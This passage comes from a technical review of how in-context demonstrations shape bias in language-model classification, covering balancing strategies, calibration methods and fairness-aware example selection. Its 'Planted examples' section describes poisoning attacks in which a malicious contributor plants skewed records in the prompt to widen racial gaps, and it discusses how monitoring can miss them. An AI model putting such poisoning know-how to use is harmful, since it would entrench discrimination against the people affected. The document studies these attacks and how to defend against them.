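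Most of these models date from 2021 to 2023. The newest, Ministral-8B from 2024, appears only in the toxicity results. Guo and colleagues didn't vary the mix of labels or genders step by step, so their results show the effect of choosing different examples more than the effect of uneven counts. When the prompt had equal numbers of men and women, OPT-6.7B's average gap was 0.17, almost the same as with random examples, although the worst gap fell to 0.33.

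Their remedy, ReBE (Remind with Bias-aware Embedding), puts a short series of trained vectors in front of the prompt. The training rewards correct answers and makes the model's internal representations more alike for sentences with the same emotion but different genders, and less alike for those with different emotions but the same gender. With random examples, ReBE reduced OPT-6.7B's worst gap from 0.47 to 0.32 and its average gap from 0.18 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 81% to 78%. The method needs training data with group labels and access to the model's internals, so developers who can only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

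### From examples to synthetic data

Skew can spread further when a model uses the examples to write new records. Developers use such synthetic data to train other programs when real data are scarce. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 20 to 100 records and had them write 5,000 more for each condition.

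In one test with the Adult data, the researchers kept the share of high earners among men in the prompt at 50% and varied the share among women. In the new records the models generated, the share of high earners among women rose roughly in proportion to the share in the prompt. The share among men stayed near 50% for the larger models but drifted for the smaller Mistral-7B. The new records matched the shares in the prompt more closely with 80 examples than with 20.

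The task usually involves copying the proportions in the examples, and the main prompts included an instruction to do so. But the models still reproduced the skew when the researchers removed that instruction.

### Planted examples

Recasens and colleagues also considered a malicious contributor to a shared collection of examples. This person can't alter the model or see other people's contributions, but controls 30% or 60% of the 80 examples in the prompt. The planted records describe believable people from one group and pair them with a chosen outcome. The researchers trained a random forest, a conventional classifier, on the resulting synthetic data and tested it on real people.

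On COMPAS, the target was African-American defendants. The table gives the absolute difference between them and everyone else in the rate of predicted reoffending:

| Model that wrote the data | None planted | 24 of 80 planted | 48 of 80 planted | F1, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.59, 0.56, 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55 |
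| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.54, 0.53, 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 |

The contributor needs to control a large share of the examples to get these effects. The planted examples were 24 of 80, or 30% of the prompt, though Recasens and colleagues describe the number as small. If the effect is proportional, one planted record would widen the gap by less than a percentage point. A contributor would have more influence over a short prompt, where two records could be a quarter of the examples.

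The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. In the table above, the random forest's gap rises from 0.12 with nothing planted to 0.29 with 48 planted records. In a separate comparison of four classifiers, also with data from Granite-8B and what appears to be the same setup, it fell from 0.52 to 0.41. The gap widened for the other three classifiers in that comparison.

Planted examples can also make direct decisions less accurate. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attack on in-context examples that lowered accuracy by up to 10% in models including GPT-4. It adds that defenses may miss such attacks because the model's weights don't change. None of these experiments measures how planted examples affect gaps between groups in direct classification. But a model receives the same text whether a skew is accidental or deliberate, so the earlier tests with skewed income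 records give some idea of the risk.

### What monitoring can detect

A developer can log the prompts a system sends and count the labels and groups in their examples. When the system retrieves examples for each query, one lopsided prompt is weak evidence of a problem, because seven "low" labels out of eight may suit that query. Averages over many prompts are more useful, since they would show whether "high" is much rarer in the examples than in the population, or whether women's queries retrieve far more "low" examples than those of similarly qualified men. Recording who supplied each example would also show when one contributor supplied a third of the examples in a prompt.

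Counting examples by one attribute at a time can miss a skew in combinations of attributes. Suppose 80% of the Black women and white men in a prompt have high incomes, but only 20% of the white women and Black men do. If the four groups are equally large, the base-rate gap is zero by sex and zero by race. Recasens and colleagues planted a pattern of this kind, and Granite-8B reproduced it. Label and group counts also don't show the order of the examples, spurious features that correlate with a label, or whether the records are true.

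Removing examples to balance the groups helps only partly. Recasens and colleagues planted 24 records in the prompt, then deleted examples until the two groups' rates there were within 0.02 of each other. On COMPAS, this reduced the later gap from 0.32 to 0.12 with Granite-8B, but only from 0.43 to 0.36 with Qwen-70B. Deleting the same number of examples at random reduced Granite-8B's gap to 0.16, so much of the benefit for that model may have come from using fewer examples. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) also found that a statistical test for unusual examples only partly protected models that classified health opinions on social media.

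Developers therefore need to check the model's decisions as well as the prompts, and overall quality scores aren't enough. F1 barely moved in the COMPAS experiment, and standard caption quality scores stayed almost constant in Xiang and colleagues' tests while gender errors shifted. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports that tampered training data can likewise worsen group fairness while overall performance holds up.

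Planting or deleting examples can even make a fairness measure look better. Recasens and colleagues planted records of young people with diabetes in a diabetes dataset. Because the models had predicted diabetes less often for young people, the gap between age groups shrank for all four models, from 0.37 to 0.19 in Qwen-70B's case. A check that looked only for a widening gap would have missed the planted records. On the income data, deleting examples to equalize the rates in Qwen-70B's prompt cut the later gap in positive predictions from 0.12 to 0.01, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 0.09 to 0.36. To detect such changes, a developer has to compare each group's errors on a separate set of cases with trustworthy labels.

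## Does balancing the examples remove the bias?

Balancing the examples can reduce bias, but not reliably. GPT-4's errors on income records were far more even between men and women with 16 balanced examples than with none. But when Li and colleagues compared balanced examples with random ones on six tasks, the gap between groups averaged 0.161 with balanced examples and 0.165 with random ones. On skin photographs, balanced examples created a gap between groups in GPT-4o's predictions where there had been almost none. The results also depend on which of at least four kinds of balance the researchers used.

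### Four targets that can conflict

A developer can aim for equal numbers of each label, equal numbers of people from each group, equal base rates across groups, or the same mix as in the population the system serves. Suppose three quarters of this population are men, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women have high incomes. A set of 40 examples could then look like this:

| Target | Men, high | Men, low | Women, high | Women, low | Base rate | Share of women | Base-rate gap |
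|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the population | 9 | 21 | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Equal labels | 18 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Equal group numbers | 6 | 14 | 2 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Equal base rates | 9 | 21 | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All except the population match | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Using equal numbers of examples with each label widens the base-rate gap from 0.20 to 0.31. Nine out of ten high earners in this population are men, so a developer who adds high earners mostly adds men. Using equal numbers from each group leaves the gap at 0.20, because each group keeps its own base rate.

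A set with ten people for each combination of sex and income level has equal labels, equal groups and equal base rates, but it no longer resembles the population. High incomes are twice as common in the set as in the population, and the set doesn't show that men have high incomes three times as often as women. Whether this is a problem depends on the developer's aim, which can't be decided from the data. The balanced set may suit a developer who wants to stop the model from using sex as evidence, but it discards useful information if the aim is to make as few errors as possible.

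Short prompts make it hard to match the population. Eight examples in these proportions would include six men, two of them with high incomes, and two women, both with low incomes. The gap in high-income rates between men and women would be 0.33.

### Balanced examples or none

The strongest evidence for balancing comes from Wang and colleagues, who had also tested skewed prompts on income records. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 examples in which men and women had high incomes equally often, then tested each prompt on 200 people. Among those people, the share with high incomes was 50 percentage points higher for men than for women.

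| Model | Balanced examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 0.084 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 63.5% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 78.0% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 32 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity difference of 0.5 on this test set, because that is the real gap between the groups. GPT-4's difference was 0.71 without examples, which is too high, and 0.38 with 16 examples, which is too low, so the fall is not clearly an improvement.

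The equalized odds difference is more informative because a perfect classifier would score zero. GPT-4's score of 0.95 means that, for at least one of the two true labels, it answered "high" for nearly all the men and almost none of the women. Sixteen examples cut the score to 0.27, a change far too large to be due to chance.

Accuracy fell at the same time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a possible tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. Some arithmetic makes that more precise. If the test set had equal numbers of men and women, a program that answered "high" for every man and "low" for every woman would have an accuracy of

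(men's base rate + 1 − women's base rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75%

GPT-3.5 scored 73.0% without examples, no better than this crude rule. Adding 32 balanced examples lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points. On a test set with no gap, where sex doesn't help predict the answer, they lowered it by only about 2 points, from 63.5% to 61.5%. Most of the accuracy lost on the first test set had therefore probably come from guessing by sex, or by something correlated with it, such as being a husband.

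This experiment can't show that balance caused the improvement, because Wang and colleagues didn't try 16 or 32 unbalanced examples on the same test set. Adding any examples, balanced or not, might have made GPT-4 rely less on a person's sex. In their earlier experiment, prompts with a base-rate gap of 0.5 produced about the same disparity as balanced ones.

### Balanced examples or random ones

Li and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They gave GPT-4o-mini 16 examples, either random or chosen so that half came from each group and half had the favorable label. Their definition of balance fixes only these two totals, so it doesn't guarantee equal base rates within the groups. They tested on data with the natural mix of people. These are the demographic parity differences, averaged over three runs:

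| Decision and group | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| Income, by race | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 0.213 | 0.015 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.393 | 0.551 |
| Credit default, by sex | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Credit default, by age | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.165 | 0.161 |

The gap in true positive rates averaged 0.165 with both kinds of prompt and 0.247 with no examples. This suggests that much of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have occurred without balancing.

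The averages hide two large changes in opposite directions. Balancing almost removed the gap between men and women in predicted reoffending but widened the gap between racial groups from 0.393 to 0.551. With only three runs, either change could be due to the particular defendants in the prompts. A developer who had checked only one of these attributes and assumed the other changed in the same direction would have been wrong.

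Balancing the examples had the same effect on the gaps by race in income predictions for all four newer models in the study, including GPT-5. The false positive figures below follow from two other measures the researchers report.

| Average over the four models | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 78% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.135 | 0.089 |
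| Gap in false positive rates | 0.067 | 0.109 |

About a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so a prompt in which half the examples are high earners overstates the base rate. The models probably answered "high" more often as a result. They then missed fewer high earners, which narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but they also made more false positives, which were spread unevenly across groups. Whether balancing helped these models depends on which error matters more. A loan applicant, for instance, would care most about being wrongly refused, while a lender would care most about wrongly approving a loan.

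### Equal labels and rare answers

The case for balancing labels is stronger when one answer is rare, because a random set of examples might leave it out. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared random examples with sets that contained one, two or three examples of every label. Both kinds of prompt had the same total number of examples and the same list of allowed answers. They tested three open models on four datasets and repeated each test with ten different draws of examples.

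The most uneven dataset has tweets that express anger, sadness, joy or optimism, and only 9% of the test tweets are optimistic. The table shows the F1 score for optimism:

| Model | Random examples | Equal labels, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 |

The two smaller models gained 5 to 6 F1 points, and the largest gained about 1. F1 counts false alarms, so the models can't have gained just by answering "optimism" more often.

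The gain from balancing may come from including the rare label at all, rather than from making the counts equal. If the examples have the same mix as the test tweets, a random set of eight contains no optimistic tweet about 48% of the time. Guaranteeing one such example might achieve much of what full balancing does, but Szczęsny and colleagues didn't test this.

Balancing the labels also did not remove the effect of example order. On a sarcasm dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.778 when the same balanced examples appeared in different orders. Across the four datasets, alternating the labels from most to least common was the best order for both Llama models, but it beat a random order by only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

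*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) recommends equal labels for a different task, simulating people's answers to surveys. It found that the mix of examples strongly affected accuracy when a model predicted how people in a US travel survey got around. But this sensitivity doesn't show that an equal mix is best. A simulated survey should reproduce how common each answer is, and if most trips are by car, a prompt with as many bus trips as car trips gives the model the wrong proportions.

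### Equal group numbers

The case for equalizing the groups is weaker, because doing so can leave both the label mix and the gap in base rates unchanged. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* tested it on models built for tables, which can take thousands of rows as context, so the results don't depend on a few unusual people. These models also weren't trained on text about men and women, which removes one source of bias.

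The researchers dropped rows at random from the larger group until the groups were equal. They used eight datasets and averaged over ten runs of five-fold cross-validation, a procedure that uses every row for testing in turn. The figures below are demographic parity differences for the model TabPFN, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Random rows | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 14.21 | 14.08 |
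| Employment | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Public health insurance | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Commuting time | 9.79 | 10.14 |
| Moving house | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| Diabetes | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| German Credit | 5.14 | 5.92 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 14.54 | 15.06 |

The paper calls the improvement marginal, but on this measure the gap did not shrink on average. It shrank on three datasets, grew on four and stayed the same on one, and every change was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the income data, the model could still infer a person's gender from the other columns 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% before.

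This fits the example with 40 people, since dropping men at random leaves each group's base rate about the same. Some of these datasets may also have started with nearly equal numbers of men and women, which would leave little to correct.

Aguirre and colleagues tested equal group numbers on language models. They used 12 models and three tasks: detecting hate speech aimed at different racial groups, identifying people's occupations from their biographies, and judging sentiment in tweets written in African-American or Standard American English. Each prompt had ten examples, chosen in one of five ways. The table gives the average gap between groups in the share of true cases that the models recognized, in percentage points:

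| Selection | Hate speech | Occupations | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 13.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Random | 21.1 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 17.8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Only from the test person's group | 20.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Most similar texts | 22.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Most varied texts | 22.7 | 11.6 | 3.3 |

No selection rule was consistently the fairest. Compared with random selection, choosing equal numbers of examples from each group narrowed the average gap on two tasks and widened it slightly on the third. The effect also varied by model. On hate speech, it reduced the gap from 28.9 to 18.5 points for Llama 2 13B Chat and from 26.0 to 20.5 for OpenAI's davinci-003, but increased it from 19.5 to 21.4 for GPT-3.5 and from 16.2 to 17.4 for Flan-UL2.

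Leaving out the examples gave the smallest gap on two tasks, but partly because the models then performed badly for everyone. On occupations, their average F1 was 39 without examples and between 62 and 66 with them. Models given examples can also have a small gap because they perform badly. On hate speech, UL2 had a gap of exactly zero with two of the selection rules, but its F1 was slightly below that of random guessing.

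Aguirre and colleagues also added each person's group to the prompt, in case the models could use it to correct themselves. This also had mixed effects on fairness. They conclude that developers have to measure fairness for each model and task, because neither accuracy nor the selection rule predicts it well.

### A gap that appeared with balanced examples

Xu and colleagues came closest to an ideal test of balancing. In their skin-cancer prompts, a quarter of the lesions were malignant for both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, as in the test photographs. They varied only the number of examples.

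With no examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often for both skin-tone groups. With more balanced examples, it called them malignant about 10 percentage points more often for dark-skinned patients. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of about 20 points in the same direction with no examples, and adding examples reduced it modestly. On chest X-rays, neither model showed much of a gap between men and women with any number of examples.

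With so few test photographs, GPT-4o's gap again amounts to only about five patients, which isn't strong evidence of a lasting difference.

Xu and colleagues also found that examples raised GPT-4o's F1 for dark-skinned patients and lowered it for light-skinned ones. This happened whether all the examples showed dark skin, all showed light skin, or half showed each, so the mix of skin tones can't explain it. The test set had only about 13 malignant lesions per group, so a few changed answers could move F1 a lot.

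One possible cause is a general rise in the model's probabilities, which would affect dark-skinned patients more if more of them were borderline cases. Balancing the base rates would not prevent this, because the difference would come from how the model rates the test images. Xu and colleagues didn't have access to the label probabilities, so they couldn't check this explanation.

They still advise developers to match the prompt's base rates to the target population, both overall and within each group, to avoid teaching the model a wrong base rate. But where the groups' real rates differ, a matched prompt shows the model that difference. The experiment shows that even a well-matched prompt needs testing on each group separately.

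### Examples drawn only from women

Hu and colleagues argue that developers should favor the underrepresented group instead of balancing the examples. In their main experiment, GPT-3.5 judged whether people's incomes were high or low after seeing eight examples. They compared a fully balanced prompt with two prompts whose examples were all women. One of these used both income labels equally often, and the other used only one label. They tested each prompt with five sets of examples on 512 people, half men and half women, with high and low incomes equally common in each group.

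| Measure | No examples | Balanced | Women, both labels | Women, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.6% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.223 | 0.169 | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.320 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.191 |
| Equalized odds ratio | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

All three prompts were fairer than a prompt with no examples, but the differences between them were small. With both labels in the prompt, using only examples of women reduced the demographic parity difference by 0.011, or about three people in a group of 256 (the test set has 256 women and 256 men).

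The published standard errors make this difference look more certain than it is. They equal the standard deviation over the five sets divided by 5, when the right divisor is √5. With the published figures, 0.011 is 3.4 standard errors from zero. With the corrected ones, it is

0.011 / √(0.0019² + 0.0070²) ≈ 1.5 standard errors

so chance could easily explain it. The best evidence for women-only prompts is the equalized odds ratio, where the prompt with one label beat the balanced prompt by about 2.4 corrected standard errors. (This ratio is the smaller of two ratios between the groups, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates.) The equalized odds difference, however, was slightly worse with the same prompt.

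Hu and colleagues also tested other models and a dataset of credit card clients in Taiwan. The demographic parity differences were:

| Model and task | No examples | Balanced | Women, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, income | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.156 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, income | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| Davinci-003, credit | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| GPT-3.5, credit | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
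| GPT-4 Turbo, credit | 0.297 | 0.055 | 0.047 |

Women-only prompts produced a smaller gap than balanced prompts in four of these five cases, though sometimes by only two people. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet, which had its smallest gap with no examples. Balanced examples widened that gap less than examples of only women or only men. Examples helped most in the models that started with the largest gaps, but balanced examples widened the gap in two models that started with small ones.

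#### What relabeling showed

To find out why women-only prompts might help, Hu and colleagues changed one field at a time in two sets of examples, one of women and one of men. Half the people in each set had high incomes. Changing the recorded sex had a consistent effect on the demographic parity difference. It rose from 0.145 to 0.227 when the researchers relabeled all the women as men, and fell from 0.203 to 0.168 when they relabeled all the men as women.

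The changes mostly affected predictions for the group named in the prompt. Describing the women as men raised the share of men whom GPT-3.5 predicted to have high incomes from 50% to 55%. Describing the men as women raised the share of women predicted to have high incomes from 21% to 24%. This fits the idea that models learn a separate base rate for each group. GPT-3.5 tends to underestimate women's incomes, and examples in which half the women have high incomes raise its estimate. A women-only prompt has twice as many examples of women as a gender-balanced prompt of the same length.

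If that is the explanation, the benefit depends on the test set. Half the women in Hu and colleagues' test set had high incomes, compared with about 11% in the full Adult data. On data with the natural mix, Li and colleagues found no average advantage for women-only or other single-group prompts. Single-group prompts with equal numbers of both labels produced the same average gap as balanced prompts (0.161), and those with only favorable labels produced a larger one (0.187).

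Changing the income labels gave a stranger result. Hu and colleagues report that when they relabeled every example "high income", GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes less often, the opposite of majority label bias. But the paper is inconsistent about which condition is which. Its account of this experiment uses the code 0 for all "high" and 1 for all "low", while its list of prompt types uses the codes the other way round. The shares of "high" predictions below follow from the published true and false positive rates:

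| Examples | Original labels | Condition coded 1 | Condition coded 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43% | 41% | 27% |
| Men | 31% | 28% | 20% |

The large drop is ordinary majority label bias if 0 means all "low", but it goes strongly against that bias if 0 means all "high". In either case, labeling everyone "high" did not raise the share of "high" predictions.

In the relabeling tests, half the records in each set no longer matched their labels, which may have distorted the model's predictions. With genuine records that all had the same label, GPT-3.5 predicted "high" for about 40% of people, nearly the same as with a balanced prompt. The instructions named both possible answers, which may have made the model less sensitive to the label mix. The relabeling tests also used only one set of women and one of men, so they are more useful for identifying a possible mechanism than for estimating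 the size of its effect.

### When balancing helps and when it harms

Balancing is most likely to help when the examples cause the problem. A random set may leave out a rare label or show a large gap between groups that doesn't exist in the population. A developer can find such faults by counting the examples, and can correct them with little risk.

Balancing the examples does little when it equalizes something that wasn't driving the bias. Equalizing group numbers is the clearest case, because the groups can still have different base rates. An even mix may also be too weak to offset what a model learned in training. *Bias after Prompting* found that Llama 3 8B's gender bias across occupations had a correlation of at least 0.90 with its built-in bias, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained or how stereotyped they were. That correlation would be the same even if the examples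 had halved every bias, and the paper found the least bias with 100 examples that went against the stereotypes. Reducing a built-in bias may therefore take examples that lean the other way, which risks overcorrecting.

Balancing the examples can do harm when the population isn't balanced and the model treats the prompt's base rate as the population's. It can also harm a model that treated groups roughly equally without examples, as happened with GPT-4o on skin photographs and Claude 3 Sonnet on incomes. Counting the examples wouldn't predict either problem.

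A developer can check whether balancing removes the bias by testing the model with no examples, random examples and balanced examples. The test cases should have the same proportions as the population, and the comparison should cover each group's true and false positive rates. One set of each kind of example isn't enough, because results can vary between sets with the same makeup. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the demographic parity difference ranged from 0.145 to 0.180 across five sets of examples of women with the same label counts. That spread was three times the average advantage over balanced prompts.

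## What do calibration and fairness-aware selection achieve?

Calibration can remove much of a model's overall preference for one label, but it corrects everyone's probabilities in the same way, so it doesn't reliably narrow gaps between groups. Testing candidate examples for fairness before using them has worked better. *Let The Jury Decide* (Halim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method cut the demographic parity difference on income records from an average of 0.25 with random examples to 0.11, while plain balancing raised it to 0.29. But the method can take tens of thousands of extra predictions, and the evidence for it comes from a few datasets and fairly small models.

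### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues reasoned that an input with no content should not favor any label. To apply their method, a developer keeps the demonstrations, puts "N/A" where the new input would go, and records the probability of each label. The developer then divides the label probabilities for every real input by these values:

corrected score of y = p(y | x, C) / p(y | "N/A", C)

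The prediction is the label with the highest corrected score.

With one negative and one positive film review in the prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Suppose it then rates a new review 58% positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the prediction changes to "negative". After the scores are rescaled to sum to one, "positive" has 46%. A review that started at 90% drops to 85% and stays positive. The correction in effect raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

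"N/A" may not be perfectly neutral, so Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word. The choice of input affects accuracy. With one demonstration on SST-2, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the neutral input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.0% with the average of the three.

Calibration helped the smaller GPT-3 most. With four film reviews in the prompt, it raised that model's accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the largest version's from 93.6% to 94.3%. On the task with 14 topics, adding a single demonstration had lowered the smaller model's accuracy, but with calibration the same demonstration raised it from 38.7% to 61.6%. This suggests that calibration removed much of the majority label bias. However, the labels in both datasets are equally common, so the even split that calibration aims for matched the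 data.

### Better estimates of the preference

A content-free input can be misleading when the task involves two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes". Contextual calibration then subtracts a preference that the model doesn't have on real inputs. This lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

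Domain-context calibration, a method by Fei and colleagues, replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's texts. It averages the label probabilities over 20 strings, each as long as a typical input. This accounts for a label preference that comes from the task's vocabulary, but the method also failed on QNLI, with an accuracy of 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental connections between the random words.

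Their own method, batch calibration, averages the label probabilities over real inputs, which don't need labels. About ten inputs were enough for good results, and a developer can keep updating the average as more arrive. These are the average accuracies over 13 tasks, with one demonstration of each label:

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
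| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration still made PaLM 2-L about 3 points worse on both tasks that involve recognizing paraphrases. A developer who has some labeled cases can guard against such losses by tuning the strength of the correction, from none to full or beyond. Tuning raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by another point, and its accuracy on one task, CB, from 75.0% to 83.9%.

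*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* divides the model's label probabilities by the label marginal, estimated from inputs the model generates itself. Across 12 tasks and 12 models with up to 33 billion weights, this raised average macro-F1 by up to 27 points. It also made results depend less on which demonstrations were used. For GPT2-XL on news topics, it reduced the standard deviation across ten sets of demonstrations from 0.25 to 0.03, while contextual calibration reduced it to 0.10.

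Reif and Schwartz calibrate the model with the demonstrations themselves. Their leave-one-out calibration removes one demonstration at a time, so that the model can't copy the answer from the prompt, and has the model classify it from the others. They average the resulting probabilities within each label first and then across labels, so that a majority label doesn't distort the estimate. Suppose a prompt has six examples of people with "high" incomes and two with "low" incomes, and the model gives "high" an average probability of 0.90 on the "high" examples and 0.60 on the "low" ones. The plain average is 0.825, but it is partly due to most of the people in the examples having high incomes. The average of the two label averages is 0.75.

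One drawback is that removing an example changes the mix. Taking a "low" example out of this prompt leaves six "high" examples and only one "low". If the prompt had only one "low" example, the model would have to classify it with no examples of that label. The estimate for a rare label is therefore least reliable in highly skewed prompts, which most need correction.

#### Results on 279 tasks

Reif and Schwartz compared three of these methods on 279 tasks and ten models (base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon with 7 to 40 billion parameters). Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all. It made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models and sometimes in base models. Domain-context calibration helped when there were few or no demonstrations, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz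 suggest that these models were trained on few nonsensical inputs, so their outputs on such inputs are a poor guide to their outputs on real ones.

With eight or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration did clearly better than both. It performed nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning on 16 further examples and had lower scores on both bias measures. Part of the improvement in BiasScore is by design, because the method aims for the same even average that BiasScore uses as its reference point. The better performance and more even accuracy across labels are stronger evidence, although accuracy still differed considerably between labels on some tasks.

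### When an even split is the wrong target

All of these methods treat the labels as equally likely unless the developer changes the target, so they can introduce an error when one label is more common. Batch calibration is especially prone to this error because it treats the average prediction for real people as a bias.

Suppose 25% of the population has a high income, and a model with a balanced prompt works from a base rate of 50%. It gives "high" an average probability of 0.70 for people with high incomes and 0.30 for everyone else. Over a batch of real people, the average is

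0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40

Batch calibration corrects for this as if it were a preference for "low", reducing the threshold for "high" from 0.50 to 0.40. The threshold should have risen to 0.75, because by the earlier Bayesian calculation, answering "high" minimizes errors only above that value. Leave-one-out calibration would average 0.70 and 0.30 to get 0.50 and leave the threshold unchanged, which is closer but still too low.

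A developer who knows the population's base rate can fix this by multiplying the corrected scores by the real label frequencies, as in the prior correction described earlier. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* includes this factor in its formula but sets the frequencies equal in its experiments, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic in many applications. They also tried to estimate the real frequencies from unlabeled data, partly with a procedure by Saerens and colleagues, but the estimates were so unstable that performance could fall below that of the uncorrected model.

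### Why calibration doesn't close group gaps

Contextual calibration divides everyone's odds by the same number, so it leaves the order of their scores unchanged. It can even widen a gap in decisions. Suppose a skewed prompt leads a model to give "high" a probability of 0.70 for a man and 0.55 for a woman with an otherwise identical record. The model predicts "high" for both. If it gives "high" a probability of 0.618 when the input is "N/A", calibration lowers the man's probability to 0.59 and the woman's to 0.43, so only he still gets "high".

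A developer could calculate a separate correction for each group. That requires knowing everyone's group and holding groups, such as men and women, to different thresholds, which may be unlawful in lending or hiring. The calibration studies above measure accuracy and label bias, not gaps between groups of people, so they don't show how often ordinary calibration narrows or widens those gaps.

Practical limits also matter. Every method needs the label probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. The extra work for each set of demonstrations varies:

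| Method | Inputs for estimating the preference | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Three placeholders | 3 predictions |
| Domain-context | Strings of random words | 20 predictions |
| Batch | Real inputs without labels | None |
| Generative | Inputs the model writes | 100 texts to generate and classify |
| Leave-one-out | The demonstrations | 1 prediction per demonstration |

With a fixed prompt, this extra work is trivial because the developer does it only once. A system that retrieves new demonstrations for every query has to repeat it each time. Batch calibration is also harder to use in such a system because each input may have a different prompt.

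### Searching for a fairer set of examples

A uniform correction isn't enough to close a gap between groups, so several researchers have tried to choose better examples. *On Demonstration Selection for Improving Fairness in Language Models* argues that this approach is practical because fine-tuning is expensive and outsiders can't inspect the internals of many of the most powerful models.

A selection method can target the gap between groups only if its score includes fairness. DemoShapley, the method of Xie and colleagues, scores only accuracy, so any gain in fairness is a side effect. An example that raises accuracy by 5 points for men and lowers it by 2 for women would get a good score if the groups were the same size. The scores do help find examples that improve accuracy. On financial news, GPT-J reached an accuracy of 65.2% with 16 film reviews chosen this way, compared with 53.2% with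 random ones.

Hu and colleagues' method, FCG (Fairness via Clustering-Genetic), selects examples using a score that combines predictive performance with fairness on a validation set, so it needs both true labels and group labels. It first clusters similar records and takes representatives from the clusters, which gives a smaller and more varied pool. A genetic search then tests many combinations of examples from that pool, keeps the higher-scoring ones and uses them to build new candidates.

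#### FairICL

Bhaila, Van and colleagues (2024), in *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables*, try to weaken the link between group and outcome before choosing any examples. Their method, FairICL, starts from 30,000 records in Adult, where men have high incomes more often than women. They generate another 30,000 artificial records as follows:

1. Choose "high" or "low" income with equal probability.
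2. Choose education, occupation and other attributes one after another, each time from real records that match the choices so far.
3. Choose sex at random, and then choose marital status and family relationship to fit it.

In the artificial records, about half of the men and half of the women have high incomes, but income is still linked to occupation. Bhaila and colleagues then train ten new vectors that, placed before the prompt, help a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model predict incomes in the combined data. They call what these vectors represent a latent concept. They then rank the real records by how strongly each one leads the model to predict the trained vectors, and draw four demonstrations for each query from the top 100.

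The test sets had 250 people for each combination of sex and income, so correct predictions would produce no gap between men and women. The last two columns give the differences between the sexes in positive predictions and true positive rates.

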